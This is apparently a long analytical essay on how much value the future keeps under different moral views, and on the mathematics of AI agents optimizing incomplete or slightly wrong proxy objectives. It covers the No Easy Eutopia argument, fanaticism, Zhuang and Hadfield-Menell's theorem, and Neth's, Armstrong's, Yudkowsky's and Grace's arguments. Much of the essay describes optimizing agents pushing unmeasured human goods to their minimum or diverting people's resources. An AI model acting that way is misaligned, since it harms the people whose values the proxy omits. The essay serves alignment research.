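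### *No Easy Eutopia*

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how much of the attainable value humanity would get if it survived but nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. They assign extinction a value of 0 and a "best feasible future", at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. They call a future "mostly-great" if its value is above 0.5 and a "eutopia" if it is above 0.9. They define these values by comparison with gambles, so a guaranteed future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction.

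A moral view is "fussy" to the extent that few futures count as mostly-great on it, for instance under 1% of those likely to arise without a deliberate effort to achieve one, and "easygoing" to the extent that many do. Most people would probably choose a certain common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction, which suggests that we should be easygoing. Moorhouse and MacAskill share this intuition but conclude that it is mistaken.

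The first argument is that one serious moral error can remove most of the value from an otherwise excellent world. Earlier societies accepted slavery and the subjugation of women, and often even the victims did not see these as wrong. Today's world looks deeply flawed on most moral views, though for different reasons. A religious conservative may point to the decline of faith, an environmentalist to the destruction of ecosystems, and others to the tens of billions of animals that live in misery on farms each year.

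A rich and free society could make comparable errors without noticing. It might have too few people, or too many at a low level of well-being. If it treated digital minds as property, most of its population could live much worse than necessary. If it gave them full voting rights, they might soon outvote humans and abandon distinctively human values. It might also misjudge whether only bliss matters, and either fill space with blissful machines that lack knowledge and friendship or pursue those goods at the expense of bliss. For many of these questions, no option is safe on every reasonable view.

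To show how such errors combine, they model the value of the future as the product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the mean value is about 0.03, the 75th percentile is 0.034, and the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48. Fewer than 2% of futures reach even half of that last value. The result depends on multiplying the factors. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has a value of only 0.1, but it would be worth 0.82 if the factors were averaged. They defend multiplication with the example of a person whose life goes well in every respect except for severe depression.

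Their second argument classifies moral views by how the greatest attainable value depends on resources:

| Type of view | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded, faster than linear | Fussy | Even more demanding than linear views, and very implausible |
| Unbounded, linear | Fussy | Needs most resources, put to almost exactly the best use |
| Unbounded, slower than linear | Set aside | Less plausible and fussier than bounded views |
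| Ceiling on the value of the whole universe | Fussy | Linear in practice |
| High ceiling on humanity's contribution | Fussy | Linear in practice |
| Low ceiling on humanity's contribution, good and bad counted separately | Fussy | A trace of bad spoils the result |
| Low ceiling on humanity's contribution, bad subtracted from good first | Easygoing | Faces several other objections |

If value grows linearly with resources, a perfect civilization confined to the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. A civilization that controlled every galaxy would also need to use them well, because some uses of a resource probably produce far more value than almost all others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience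 at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about value, because the survey concerns intensity and, as Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge, remarks like Russell's are probably hyperbole. More generally, they argue that the best arrangement of matter might be anything from a planet with a long history to a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. An agent that chose among so many possibilities for reasons other than their value would be unlikely to pick one even half as good as the best.

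If the ceiling on value is low enough, having more resources can make up for using them inefficiently. If an agent uses all its resources at 1% of the best efficiency, it achieves 1% of the best possible value when value is linear in resources. On the satiable curve with R = 1,000k, it achieves more than 99.9%, because the result is the same as using 10k of resources at the best efficiency.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that few bounded views have a ceiling of this kind. The most natural bounded view puts the ceiling on the value of the universe as a whole. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, note that our biosphere may be one of many, perhaps infinitely many. Humanity could then change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. How short depends on the curve. On the exponential curve used here, the share kept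 depends only on R/k, however much value exists elsewhere. If k were small compared with humanity's resources, humanity's contribution would be minuscule but would still level off as those resources grew. The argument therefore works for curves that bend only on the scale of the whole universe.

The alternative, a ceiling on the value of the difference humanity makes, can lead someone to prefer the worse of two prospects for the universe. Suppose other civilizations have produced either 0 or 10 units of value, with equal probability. Option A adds 5 units in either case, for a total of 5 or 15. Option B adds 15.1 units if they have produced nothing and removes 4.9 if they have produced 10, for a total of 15.1 or 5.1. Each option gives an even chance of a low or high total, and both of B's totals are 0.1 higher than A's. But someone whose valuation of humanity's contribution levels off early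 gives little weight to B's larger possible gain and chooses A.

Such a view also needs a way to combine good and bad things. One way is to count them separately, applying the curve to each and adding the results, with bad things negative. Another is to subtract the bad from the good first and then apply the curve once. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare 10 units of good and 1 of bad with 5 units of good and nothing bad. On a symmetric satiable curve with k = 2, the mixed outcome is worth 0.60 with separate counting and 0.99 with subtraction first. The purely good outcome is worth 0.92 either way, so it ranks above the mixed outcome with separate counting and below it with subtraction first.

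When good and bad things are counted separately, a tiny quantity of bad can keep a civilization from being mostly-great. If one star system of good things provides half the maximum possible positive value, then one star system of bad things provides half of an equally large maximum negative value. A civilization across 10^22 stars would therefore fail to be mostly-great if one part in 10^22 of it were bad. The same fraction of a world's wealth of $400 trillion is about four millionths of a cent. If bad things count for more than good ones, an even smaller quantity is enough.

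Subtracting first avoids this result but allows a sudden jump in value. Suffering in a million galaxies could be exactly cancled out by happiness in others, leaving a total value of zero, the same as extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would then make the whole universe mostly-great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this hard to accept and conclude that an easygoing view is unlikely to be right.

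The classification only briefly covers views on which value grows without limit but more slowly than linearly. Moorhouse and MacAskill think these views combine the problems of linear and bounded ones. But if value grows with the square root of resources, a mostly-great future would need only a quarter of the resources, provided people used them well. Losing resources would therefore matter much less than on a linear view, although the standard for using them well could still be high.

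Someone unsure which view is correct has to put them on a common scale. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, a person divides confidence equally among three views, on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is about 0.53, assuming that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. But in the 1920s astronomers learned that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under that assumption, the discovery would have cut the weight of the unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd. The methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find most plausible give more weight to the unbounded view and its demanding standards, but they think such comparisons are too difficult to support strong conclusions.

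The method used to compare moral views can reverse a decision. In the paper's example, one option offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with eutopia and extinction at 5% each. The other offers a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Using fixed endpoints strongly favours the first option, because one of the three views puts the worst feasible future at −10,000. Comparing the views in pairs, according to what they agree on, favours the second.

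### Replies to *No Easy Eutopia*

Carl Shulman, a researcher, replied to *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, the summary that MacAskill and Moorhouse posted in 2025. He argued that if value is a product of many fragile factors, improving one of them achieves little, because people will still get many others wrong. Raising the future from 10^-10 to 10^-9 of the optimum is a tenfold gain, but preventing a catastrophe in a world that would otherwise have reached the optimum is worth vastly more. MacAskill answered that this holds for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five, and that people could also improve factors together. Moorhouse added that making the factors more correlated raises the expected value of the future even if no single factor improves on average. With five factors between 0 and 1, perfect correlation would raise the expected value from 1/32 to 1/6.

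A commenter called OscarD proposed multiplying average well-being by a function of population size that flattens out. One more happy galaxy among millions would then barely change the total, so the sudden jump disappears. MacAskill agreed, and noted that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the simplest form of this view. He added that the view still has to apply only to humanity's contribution, violates separability, and probably makes near-term extinction look desirable. OscarD accepted these weaknesses and said he found linear views more likely overall.

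Others questioned whether the target matters in practice. A commenter on the copy of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* posted to the discussion site LessWrong doubted that the answers should change what anyone does now, since well-intentioned people in control of safe AI could work them out later. MacAskill thought the questions did matter but called the work exploratory. A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepted that the target is narrow but asked why anyone should aim at it if they will probably miss. The reader preferred improving the institutions and moral habits that steer society, since this could reliably lead to a very good future, though not the best one.

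Moorhouse acknowledged in the same thread that measuring everything against the best feasible future can mislead. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could still contain far more joy and freedom than all that people have enjoyed so far, even though the fraction makes it sound barren. Such a future would have an ideal loss of nearly 100% and a strongly negative actual loss.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

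If value grows linearly with resources, a tiny chance of a near-best future can be better than a guaranteed good one, which many people find unacceptable. Suppose we can choose either a guaranteed common-sense utopia around one star or a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. If the utopia uses its star as well as possible, it is worth 10^-22 of the total, while the gamble is worth about 10^-5, or nearly 10^17 times as much. Philosophers call this kind of preference fanaticism. Forethought's draft on saturation defines an extreme form, in which a gamble with a 99.99999% chance of immense suffering is better than a guaranteed billion galaxies of bliss, provided that the remaining chance leads to something good enough.

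Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024), show how reasonable-looking steps reach the same conclusion. A person has a ticket for one more year of happy life and may repeatedly exchange it for one that offers ten times as many years but multiplies the chance of getting them by 0.999. Each exchange looks attractive. After 50,000 of them, the ticket offers 10^50,000 years with a probability of about 2 × 10^-22, so the person will almost certainly get nothing. To avoid this, the person must either refuse a tenfold gain at some stage because of a tiny extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

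A satiable curve sets the point at which a person stops accepting exchanges. With k = 1,000 years, a person accepts the exchange from 1,000 years to 10,000 but refuses the next one, because 10,000 years already provides 99.995% of the possible value. The same person refuses a one-in-20,000 risk of losing everything, even for a prize a hundred thousand times as large. Someone with linear values would find this caution as unreasonable as critics find fanaticism.

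A reader of the Forethought newsletter asked why the saturation view needs a hard limit when a logarithm also has diminishing returns. With logarithmic utility, a large enough prize makes a gamble attractive however small the probability of winning, though the prize must grow exponentially as the probability falls. Only a ceiling on utility ensures that no prize makes the gamble attractive once the probability is low enough.

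Unbounded utility creates a further difficulty in the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2 units of utility if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds 1 unit to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. The game is therefore better than any prize it can give, and a player who had just won a trillion units should give them up to play again.

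The limited number of galaxies in the reachable universe may not cap how much is at stake in a gamble. That limit is uncertain, and if value is linear in resources, even a slight chance of controlling far more can dominate the expected value. Forethought points out that a utilitarian might then use our galaxies to pursue infinite value, trying the most promising method first and less likely ones later. Resources would have diminishing returns in that case, but only because the future served a very unusual purpose. The same series distinguishes judging a gamble better from recommending it, since someone could think value is linear and still follow a rule against fanatical gambles.

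Bounded utility has the opposite difficulty with very bad outcomes. If utility has a floor, further suffering hardly counts once a world is near it, so someone who counts good and bad separately could approve of vast further suffering in exchange for a little happiness. Without a floor, the worst possible future can be far worse than the best is good. If the worst is −10,000 and the best is 1, a gamble with a 0.01% chance of the worst and otherwise the best has an expected value of −0.0001, so extinction, at 0, looks preferable. MacAskill admits that the saturation view has hard-to-accept implications in very bad worlds, and suggests that every view that avoids fanaticism has similar ones.

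### What a ceiling on utility does to the loss

If utility must stay between 0 and 1, no loss can exceed 1, but a loss of 1 still means losing everything, as with the bounded reward of Marklund and colleagues. If utility has an upper limit of 1, reached in the best future, but no lower limit, an agent that creates enough suffering can cause a loss of any size.

When resources are finite, we can turn a linear utility function into a bounded one by dividing by the total. This rescales utility to run from 0 to 1 without changing any choices, and an agent that diverts 99% of the resources still removes 99% of the value. A satiable curve gives almost the same result if k is much larger than R. At R = k/100, people who keep half the resources keep 50.1% of the value.

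The share of value lost is small only when people keep far more resources than they need. On the satiable curve with plentiful resources, that share is about e^(−xR/k), so people lose about 1% or less if they keep at least 4.6k. If one star system supplies k, five out of 10^22 are enough, and an agent could take nearly everything else with little effect. Whether the agent leaves people those five depends on how its objective weighs their wants against its other goals. If it leaves them nothing, the remaining value is zero on the linear, square-root and satiable curves.

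## Objectives that leave out something people value

An agent's objective can include nearly everything people want but leave out one thing that its designers forgot or could not measure. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a single such omission could make the whole future almost worthless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later proved in a mathematical model that, under certain conditions, the harm from an omission has no limit. These claims differ because a worthless future is about as good as an empty universe, while unlimited harm would make the future far worse than that.

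### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky's thesis is that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless a goal system that has inherited human morals reliably and in detail shapes it. The inheritance must include what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards by which people judge and revise their morals. He did not lay out the whole case in one place, because he thought it depended on about three quarters of his posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Its main premises are these:

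- Valuable things appear because an agent that values them works to create them.
- Other possible minds need not share human values, which came from a particular evolutionary history.
- An agent with different values has no reason to adopt ours, since doing so would not serve its goals.
- Human value has several dimensions, and the loss of certain single dimensions would make all the rest worthless.

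The first three premises concern agents whose goals are unrelated to ours, such as one that cares only about the number of paperclips in the universe. The fourth extends the conclusion to agents whose goals are almost the same as ours.

Yudkowsky's main example of the fourth premise is boredom. A mind with almost all of human value, but without our dislike of doing the same thing over and over, would replay one highly optimized experience until the end of time, everywhere it could reach. Exploring is useful to intelligent agents, but he argues that most would stop once it no longer helped and then repeat the best option they had found. Humans want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve.

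He also imagines an agent that values everything people value except subjective experience. It could make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He says he does not know whether such an agent is possible, because consciousness still confuses him. An agent with the reverse flaw would want the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about. It would feel that it had found the perfect lover or helped a friend without having done either.

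The consciousness example is the most persuasive, because nobody in a universe without consciousness could benefit from anything. The boredom example is more controversial. On the Total View, a universe filled with one excellent experience might be close to the best possible. Counting most of the repetition as worthless requires something like MacAskill's saturation view. Hedonists, who think that only pleasure matters, would also see little wrong with a mind that had all the feelings without the achievements.

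Yudkowsky claims that more than one possible "single blow" would be fatal, but not that every omission would be. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as three qualities, and says that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value. He adds that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few. If he is right about that, an agent with the essential qualities could be wrong about much else and still produce something worthwhile.

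Some people find the thesis provincial because they would welcome a future unlike anything human. Yudkowsky would welcome one too, and expects a civilization of strange beings with incomprehensible pleasures if things go well. But wanting a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, and an agent without it would have no reason to create such a universe.

### The missing premise about resources

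These premises imply that an agent without our values will not optimize the future for them. They don't imply that the future will contain almost nothing we value, because agents produce many things without trying to. In *On the fragility of values*, Armstrong defended a version of Yudkowsky's thesis. A commenter objected that the modern world makes a lot of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximize it. Armstrong answered that the modern world mass-produces only a few of the molecules possible in nature.

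The argument therefore also needs a premise about resources. Even a moderately good future uses matter, energy and space that could serve other goals, and most of those goals would be better served by using these resources differently. An agent with such a goal has a reason to displace what we value, even without being hostile to it. If there were no such competition for resources, things we value could survive under an indifferent agent because they didn't interfere with its goal or were useful to it.

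### Why neglected features fall to their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built this competition for resources into their model. The state of the world is a list of numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each feature that people care about. The model makes the following assumptions:

- True utility u(s) rises whenever any feature rises.
- The cost c(s) also rises whenever any feature rises, and a state is affordable only if c(s) ≤ 0.
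- Each feature i has a floor bᵢ, the lowest value it can take.
- The proxy depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those.

The agent moves step by step through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can go. If the process settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lower bound in that state.

To prove this, suppose the proxy includes advertising revenue but not community well-being, and that well-being is still above its floor in the final state. The agent could then lower well-being slightly without changing the proxy, and use the freed resources to raise revenue. That would increase the proxy, so the agent could not have finished optimizing. The agent would do this even without hostility towards the community, because it would accept any fall in well-being, however large, for the smallest gain in revenue.

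The computer scientist Stuart Russell had earlier stated the idea informally, writing that a system whose objective leaves out some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". A referee of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper quoted this remark in the paper's favour.

Neth points out that the proof also covers a proxy that measures something other than what people want. Suppose people care only about learning, but a school maximizes only test scores. Learning is then the feature missing from the objective. If learning takes any time that could be used to raise scores in other ways, the school eventually reduces learning to its minimum, however closely the two were once correlated. The result doesn't show how long this takes.

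Driving an omitted feature to its minimum does not always reduce true utility. In one of Neth's examples, the features x and y share a budget, x + y ≤ 5, and true utility is x + 2y. If neither can fall below 0, the best state puts the whole budget into y, for a utility of 10. An agent that maximizes y alone reaches this state even though its objective leaves out x, whereas an agent that maximizes x alone reaches a utility of 5, half the maximum.

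### The recommender system in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell applied the model to their content recommendation system, whose proxy includes revenue and engagement quality but not content diversity or community well-being. True utility is the sum of all four features. To represent users' limited attention, the model caps the sum of the squares of the features at 100. The system starts with a chronological or random ranking, so diversity and well-being are high at first.

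As the system optimized this proxy, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell repeated this with every pair of features in the proxy. In each case, the system eventually left the designer worse off than before.

The best state sets each feature to 5, for a total utility of 20. If no feature can fall below 0, optimizing the two-feature proxy instead sets revenue and engagement quality to about 7.07 each and the other two features to 0, for a total of about 14.14. A system that started with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and the other two features at 7 would begin with a true utility of 16. Its utility could rise to 20 before falling to 14.14. The ideal loss, measured from the best state, would be 5.86, and the actual loss, measured from the starting state, would be 1.86.

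| Features in the proxy | True utility reached | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 of 4 | 14.14 | 71% |
| 3 of 4 | 17.32 | 87% |
| 4 of 4 | 20 | 100% |

These shares do not depend on the budget. With a budget of 10,000 instead of 100, optimizing the two-feature proxy would still yield 71% of the best total, but the ideal loss would be ten times as large, at 58.6. People would no longer end up worse off than at the start, because any budget above 128 brings the final total above the starting total of 16.

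Lower floors would not make the outcome in this example worse. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity below 0 would use up attention that could go to revenue. The model's assumption that lowering a feature always frees resources holds for a sum of squares only above 0. The example therefore shows true utility rising and then falling, but not unlimited harm.

### The theorem on unlimited harm

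For unlimited harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a condition on true utility and cost together. For every number t, consider the affordable states with a true utility of at least t:

{s : c(s) ≤ 0 and u(s) ≥ t}

The condition, which Neth calls Compactness, is that this set is compact for every t. A set of points in ordinary space is compact if it includes its edges and does not stretch to infinity. So anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach states that are either infeasible or worth less than t.

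The theorem is that Compactness is equivalent to the following condition: for every proxy that omits a feature, every omitted feature k and every number t, there is a level B such that, if the floor bₖ is below B, optimizing the proxy eventually brings true utility down to t or lower. Since t can be arbitrarily negative, there is no limit to how low true utility can fall across different cases. B depends on t, however, so a worse result may require a lower floor.

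For any t, the set of states with true utility of at least t is compact, so the proxy has a highest value within it. From the state with that value, the agent can lower the omitted feature slightly and raise an included one, which takes the proxy higher than it is anywhere in the set. An agent that optimizes completely must therefore end up outside the set, where true utility is below t. The floor only has to be low enough to allow that slight decrease in the omitted feature.

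Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give sufficient conditions for Compactness. They define a feature's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of cost when the feature rises slightly. Compactness holds if the utilities and costs of the features simply add up, if each feature's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the feature grows, and if an extra unit of a feature always costs at least some fixed amount. Diminishing returns thus have the opposite effect here from when an agent merely took a share of people's resources. As the included features grow, each further gain in them is worth less to people, but the agent keeps reducing the omitted features to achieve it.

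One of the paper's referees thought the theorem came close to restating its assumptions. In the referee's paraphrase, unlimited movement does unlimited harm unless unlimited movement without unlimited harm is possible. The referee also thought the result depended heavily on the assumption that more of every feature is always better. Another referee doubted that a single number can represent human preferences over broad tasks. Still, turning an intuition into a theorem shows which assumptions the intuition needs.

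### Neth's objections

Neth argues that Compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail.

Compactness is too weak because it guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough, and they may not be. It holds in his happiness-and-beauty example, yet maximizing happiness from (2, 2) leaves people slightly better off because beauty cannot fall below 0. If beauty could fall to −10, the agent would gain only another 0.07 units of happiness, and true utility would end at −5.68 instead of 4.25.

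The published paper lists a low floor as one of the theorem's two key criteria. An earlier supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), names only Compactness. Both versions conclude that the agent's path becomes "unboundedly undesirable in the limit". That conclusion holds only if nothing stops the omitted features from falling.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If true utility never falls below some number m, the set for t = m contains every feasible state. Lowering a feature always keeps a state feasible, and Compactness does not include the floors on features, so this set is unbounded and therefore not compact. But an incomplete proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's squashed version of happiness plus beauty violates Compactness, yet it has the same best state and the same proxy failure as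 the original.

Many people have reason to think that their utility is bounded, since unbounded utility leads to difficulties such as the St Petersburg game. If it is, the harm cannot grow without limit, and the theorem does not apply. A proxy can also be unsafe when Compactness fails. In the example with true utility x + 2y, Compactness fails because x can fall forever while y rises to compensate. An agent that maximizes x still does more harm the lower the floor on y is. With a floor of −100, it ends at x = 105 and y = −100, for a true utility of −95.

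### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth replaces Compactness with two conditions about the features that the proxy leaves out. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if at least one omitted feature is above its floor in every feasible state with the highest true utility. Optimizing the proxy drives all omitted features to their floors, so it cannot reach any of these states, and the ideal loss is greater than zero.

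He supports this condition by comparing the features to parties bargaining over fixed resources. The proxy serves only some of the parties, but a fair bargain would leave the others with something. In John Nash's bargaining solution, for example, the parties maximize the product of their gains, so a bargain that gives any party no gain scores zero.

Minimal Balance and Compactness are independent. Suppose x uses more resources than y and people value y twice as much. The constraint is 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20, true utility is x + 2y, and neither x nor y can fall below 0. Compactness holds, but Minimal Balance fails because x = 0 in the best state. An agent whose objective omits x therefore loses no utility.

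Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Optimizing the proxy then makes people worse off than they are today, so the actual loss is greater than zero. In Neth's example of the university department, research papers today have some significance, and no number of insignificant papers could make up for losing that significance. Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is at least somewhat well-rounded and things are often the way they are for a reason.

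Neither condition determines how large the loss is. Actual Balance depends only on which states are better than others, so it still holds if we stretch or squash the utility scale without changing their order. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best. Both conditions can hold even when the loss is one part in a trillion. Neth considers it an advantage that they assume so little about utility, but it also means they can't be used to tell a trivial loss from a catastrophic one.

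Actual Balance is also stricter than it has to be. In the recommender system that started with a utility of 16, a state with no community well-being can still have a utility of 17.32 if diversity remains, and so can a state with no diversity if community well-being remains. Actual Balance therefore does not hold, but the designer still ends up worse off because the proxy removes both features.

The condition becomes harder to meet as an agent's resources grow. If other goods can compensate for a missing feature, an agent with a large enough budget will eventually produce a state that lacks the feature but is still better than today's. For an agent that can reach other galaxies, Actual Balance is plausible only if nothing else can replace the missing feature, or if the feature's floor falls as resources grow.

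### One forgotten component in a hundred

In *On the fragility of values*, Armstrong used a model in which nothing can replace a missing component. True utility U is the lowest of a hundred positive components, such as friendship, love and autonomy. A programmer writes a function V that is the same as U but leaves out autonomy. An agent that maximizes V has no reason to raise autonomy above zero, so the lowest component is zero and so is U, even if the other 99 are higher than they have ever been.

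The definitions of U and V are almost identical, but V gives its highest score to a world that U ranks at the bottom. Armstrong therefore attributes the fragility to the definition of values. Adding a small error to a complete utility function does little damage. If the error always lies between 0 and 1, an agent that maximizes U plus the error loses at most 1 unit of U.

A commenter on the post went further and argued that only a process can be fragile. People who write down a twelve-digit phone number after hearing all of it will probably make a mistake, but they can do it reliably if they write digit by digit and somebody corrects them. Similarly, a programmer who must specify all human values in advance is likely to omit something, while training with feedback leaves room to correct omissions. If this is right, feedback makes a lasting omission less likely, but it does not reduce the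 loss if one survives and the agent optimizes the resulting objective.

Other commenters questioned the model itself. One thought that autonomy is mostly valuable as a means to other things, so an agent that pursued those things might supply it anyway. A libertarian disagreed, claiming to value autonomy for its own sake. Another objected that taking the minimum would force an agent to refuse excellent trades, such as one that multiplied nearly every component by a thousand but lowered a single component by 0.001%. That is true only if the component that falls is already the lowest, since the minimum depends only on that component. But most people would accept the trade even then, which is a reason to doubt that human values work like a minimum.

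If the components add up instead, the loss from omitting one is limited. For example, true utility might be V + a, where a is the value of autonomy and cannot be negative. An agent that maximizes V gets at least as much V as the best state contains, so people lose at most the value of a in that state. In the recommender example, the two omitted features contribute 10 to the best total, and the loss is 5.86. A large loss from omitting one component therefore requires that the component contribute much of the total, that it be able to fall well below zero, or that the value of other components depend on it.

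### What separates total from partial loss

To compare the ways components can combine, suppose there are a hundred of them and their squares can sum to at most 100. In the best state, each equals 1. If the agent's objective omits one, that component falls to its minimum and the other 99 rise to about 1.005.

Economists often combine goods with a power mean, which raises each component to a power ρ, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/ρ. With ρ = 1, this is the ordinary average, and a gain in one component can fully make up for a loss in another. The lower ρ is, the harder it is to make up for a missing component. The formula becomes the geometric mean as ρ approaches 0 and Armstrong's minimum as ρ approaches negative infinity.

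| How the components combine | Value kept with a floor of 0 | With a floor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average (ρ = 1) | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| ρ = 0.1 | 91% | 97% |
| ρ = 0.01 | 37% | 96% |
| Geometric mean (ρ → 0) | 0% | 96% |
| Harmonic mean (ρ = −1) | 0% | 50% |
| Minimum | 0% | 1% |

When ρ is above zero, leaving out one component loses only part of the value, although the loss reaches 63% at ρ = 0.01. When ρ is zero or below and the floor is 0, leaving out one component loses all of the value. Raising the floor to just 1% of the best level greatly reduces the loss for the geometric mean but barely changes it for the minimum.

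Yudkowsky's examples all involve the complete absence of something, such as a universe with no conscious experience. They may show that some components of value are indispensable, but not whether a small amount of such a component would be nearly enough, as it could be if total value were the geometric mean of the components, or nearly useless, as it would be if total value were the minimum.

The size of the loss also depends on the scale of utility. The product of all hundred components ranks outcomes exactly as their geometric mean does, but with a floor of 0.01 the product falls to 1.6% of its highest value, while the geometric mean falls only to 96%. To choose between these scales, people would have to consider which gambles they would accept, as with the curves for resources.

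How low the floor is often depends on where neglect stops being profitable. A meat producer that maximizes profit cuts animals' space and care to save money, and it stops when further cuts would save nothing. The animals' welfare can fall well below zero, but it need not reach the worst possible level, because deliberate cruelty would also take effort. The mathematical model doesn't distinguish neglect from deliberate harm, because it assumes that lowering a feature always frees resources. The floor on total welfare can also drop as the producer's resources grow, if it keeps adding animals. The loss then has no fixed ceiling, even if each animal's suffering does.

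Neglected features may also stay above their floors because they help the agent. For example, a company that maximizes revenue r can spend part of its budget on its workers' health h. Healthier workers bring in more revenue, so that r = 10 − h + 4√h. Revenue is 10 with no spending on health and peaks at 14 when h = 4, so health stays well above its floor although it is not part of the objective. People who value health for its own sake would want more than 4, but they lose much less than the model of pure competition predicts. This protection lasts only as long as the company needs its workers. If machines take over the work, the term 4√h disappears, and the company cuts h to zero because spending on health now only reduces revenue.

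## Objectives that are nearly right

The objectives that worried Yudkowsky and Armstrong leave out a whole component of human value. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that AI systems trained on a lot of data would leave one out. People who list human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose. Face generators, which learn from photographs, almost never omit the nose. Grace once saw one produce neon green goo instead of a face, but she guesses that developers could make such failures rare.

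Yudkowsky's examples show what happens when a component falls to zero. In Grace's view, they imply little about smaller errors, such as valuing satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy, and she does not know how to describe a slight error that would be catastrophic. She also argues that human values are a region rather than a point, because people would probably still differ somewhat after long reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. A future controlled by an AI system with values inside that region would be no worse for any of us, in expectation, than one controlled by other people. She admits that this could still be a huge loss for someone whose own ideal future was vastly better than anyone else's.

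Whether people's values converge on reflection is a separate question from whether slightly different values lead to very different futures. People might all arrive at the same values even though any remaining difference would have been disastrous, or they might keep differing in ways that barely affect how good the future is. People should expect one another's ideal futures to be nearly worthless only if their values still differ after reflection and small differences are disastrous.

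Grace asks how close an AI system's values have to be to ours. Nobody knows, and the answer depends on how we measure closeness. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, gives the example of a correct description of human values with a minus sign in front. The minus sign adds only about one bit, but an agent that optimizes the result produces the worst outcome it can. In other cases, such as a smooth bowl-shaped function, a small change in the parameters moves the best point only slightly.

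### Small errors everywhere

The simplest guarantee comes from limiting the error at every feasible outcome. Suppose the proxy v never differs from true utility u by more than ε. Let s* be the outcome with the highest true utility and p the one with the highest proxy score. Then:

u(p) ≥ v(p) − ε ≥ v(s*) − ε ≥ u(s*) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no outcome scores higher than p. The ideal loss is therefore at most 2ε. It can be that large if the proxy underrates the best outcome by ε and overrates a worse one by ε. For example, with ε = 1, outcomes worth 50 and 48 can both score 49, and choosing the second loses 2. Armstrong's error of between 0 and 1 is the case ε = ½, since subtracting ½ from every score doesn't change which outcome is chosen.

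This bound holds however hard the agent optimizes, but ε may grow with the agent's resources. Suppose true utility is never negative and the proxy is off by at most a fraction c of it at each outcome. The same reasoning shows that people keep at least (1 − c)/(1 + c) of the attainable value. That is 98% for errors of up to 1%, 82% for errors of up to 10%, and 33% for errors of up to 50%. If value is linear, losing 2% of it across billions of galaxies is an astronomical loss in absolute terms, but it still leaves a future very far from one with almost no value.

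The agent's behavior can change completely even when the loss is this small. Suppose each unit of resources can produce either happiness worth 1 or beauty worth 1.01, and a proxy swaps the two values. The agent fills the universe with happiness and produces no beauty, but people lose only about 1% of the value.

A proxy can also have large errors and do no harm. Suppose three options are worth 10, 9 and 1, and the proxy scores them at 5, 4 and 0. Its errors are up to five times the gap between the best two options, but it still picks the best. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) finds similar cases in bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the payoffs. In these cases, the agent's model of the payoffs is wrong by more than the gap between the best option and the others, but its total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of choices, so the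 average shortfall per choice tends to zero. In the worst case, however, a standard algorithm whose model is off by ρ can lose ρ on every choice.

### One large overestimate

Overestimates do more harm than underestimates. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that separates the two. In the notation used here, it is:

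ideal loss ≤ min over x of {[u(s*) − u(x)] + [u(x) − v(x)]} + max over x of [v(x) − u(x)]

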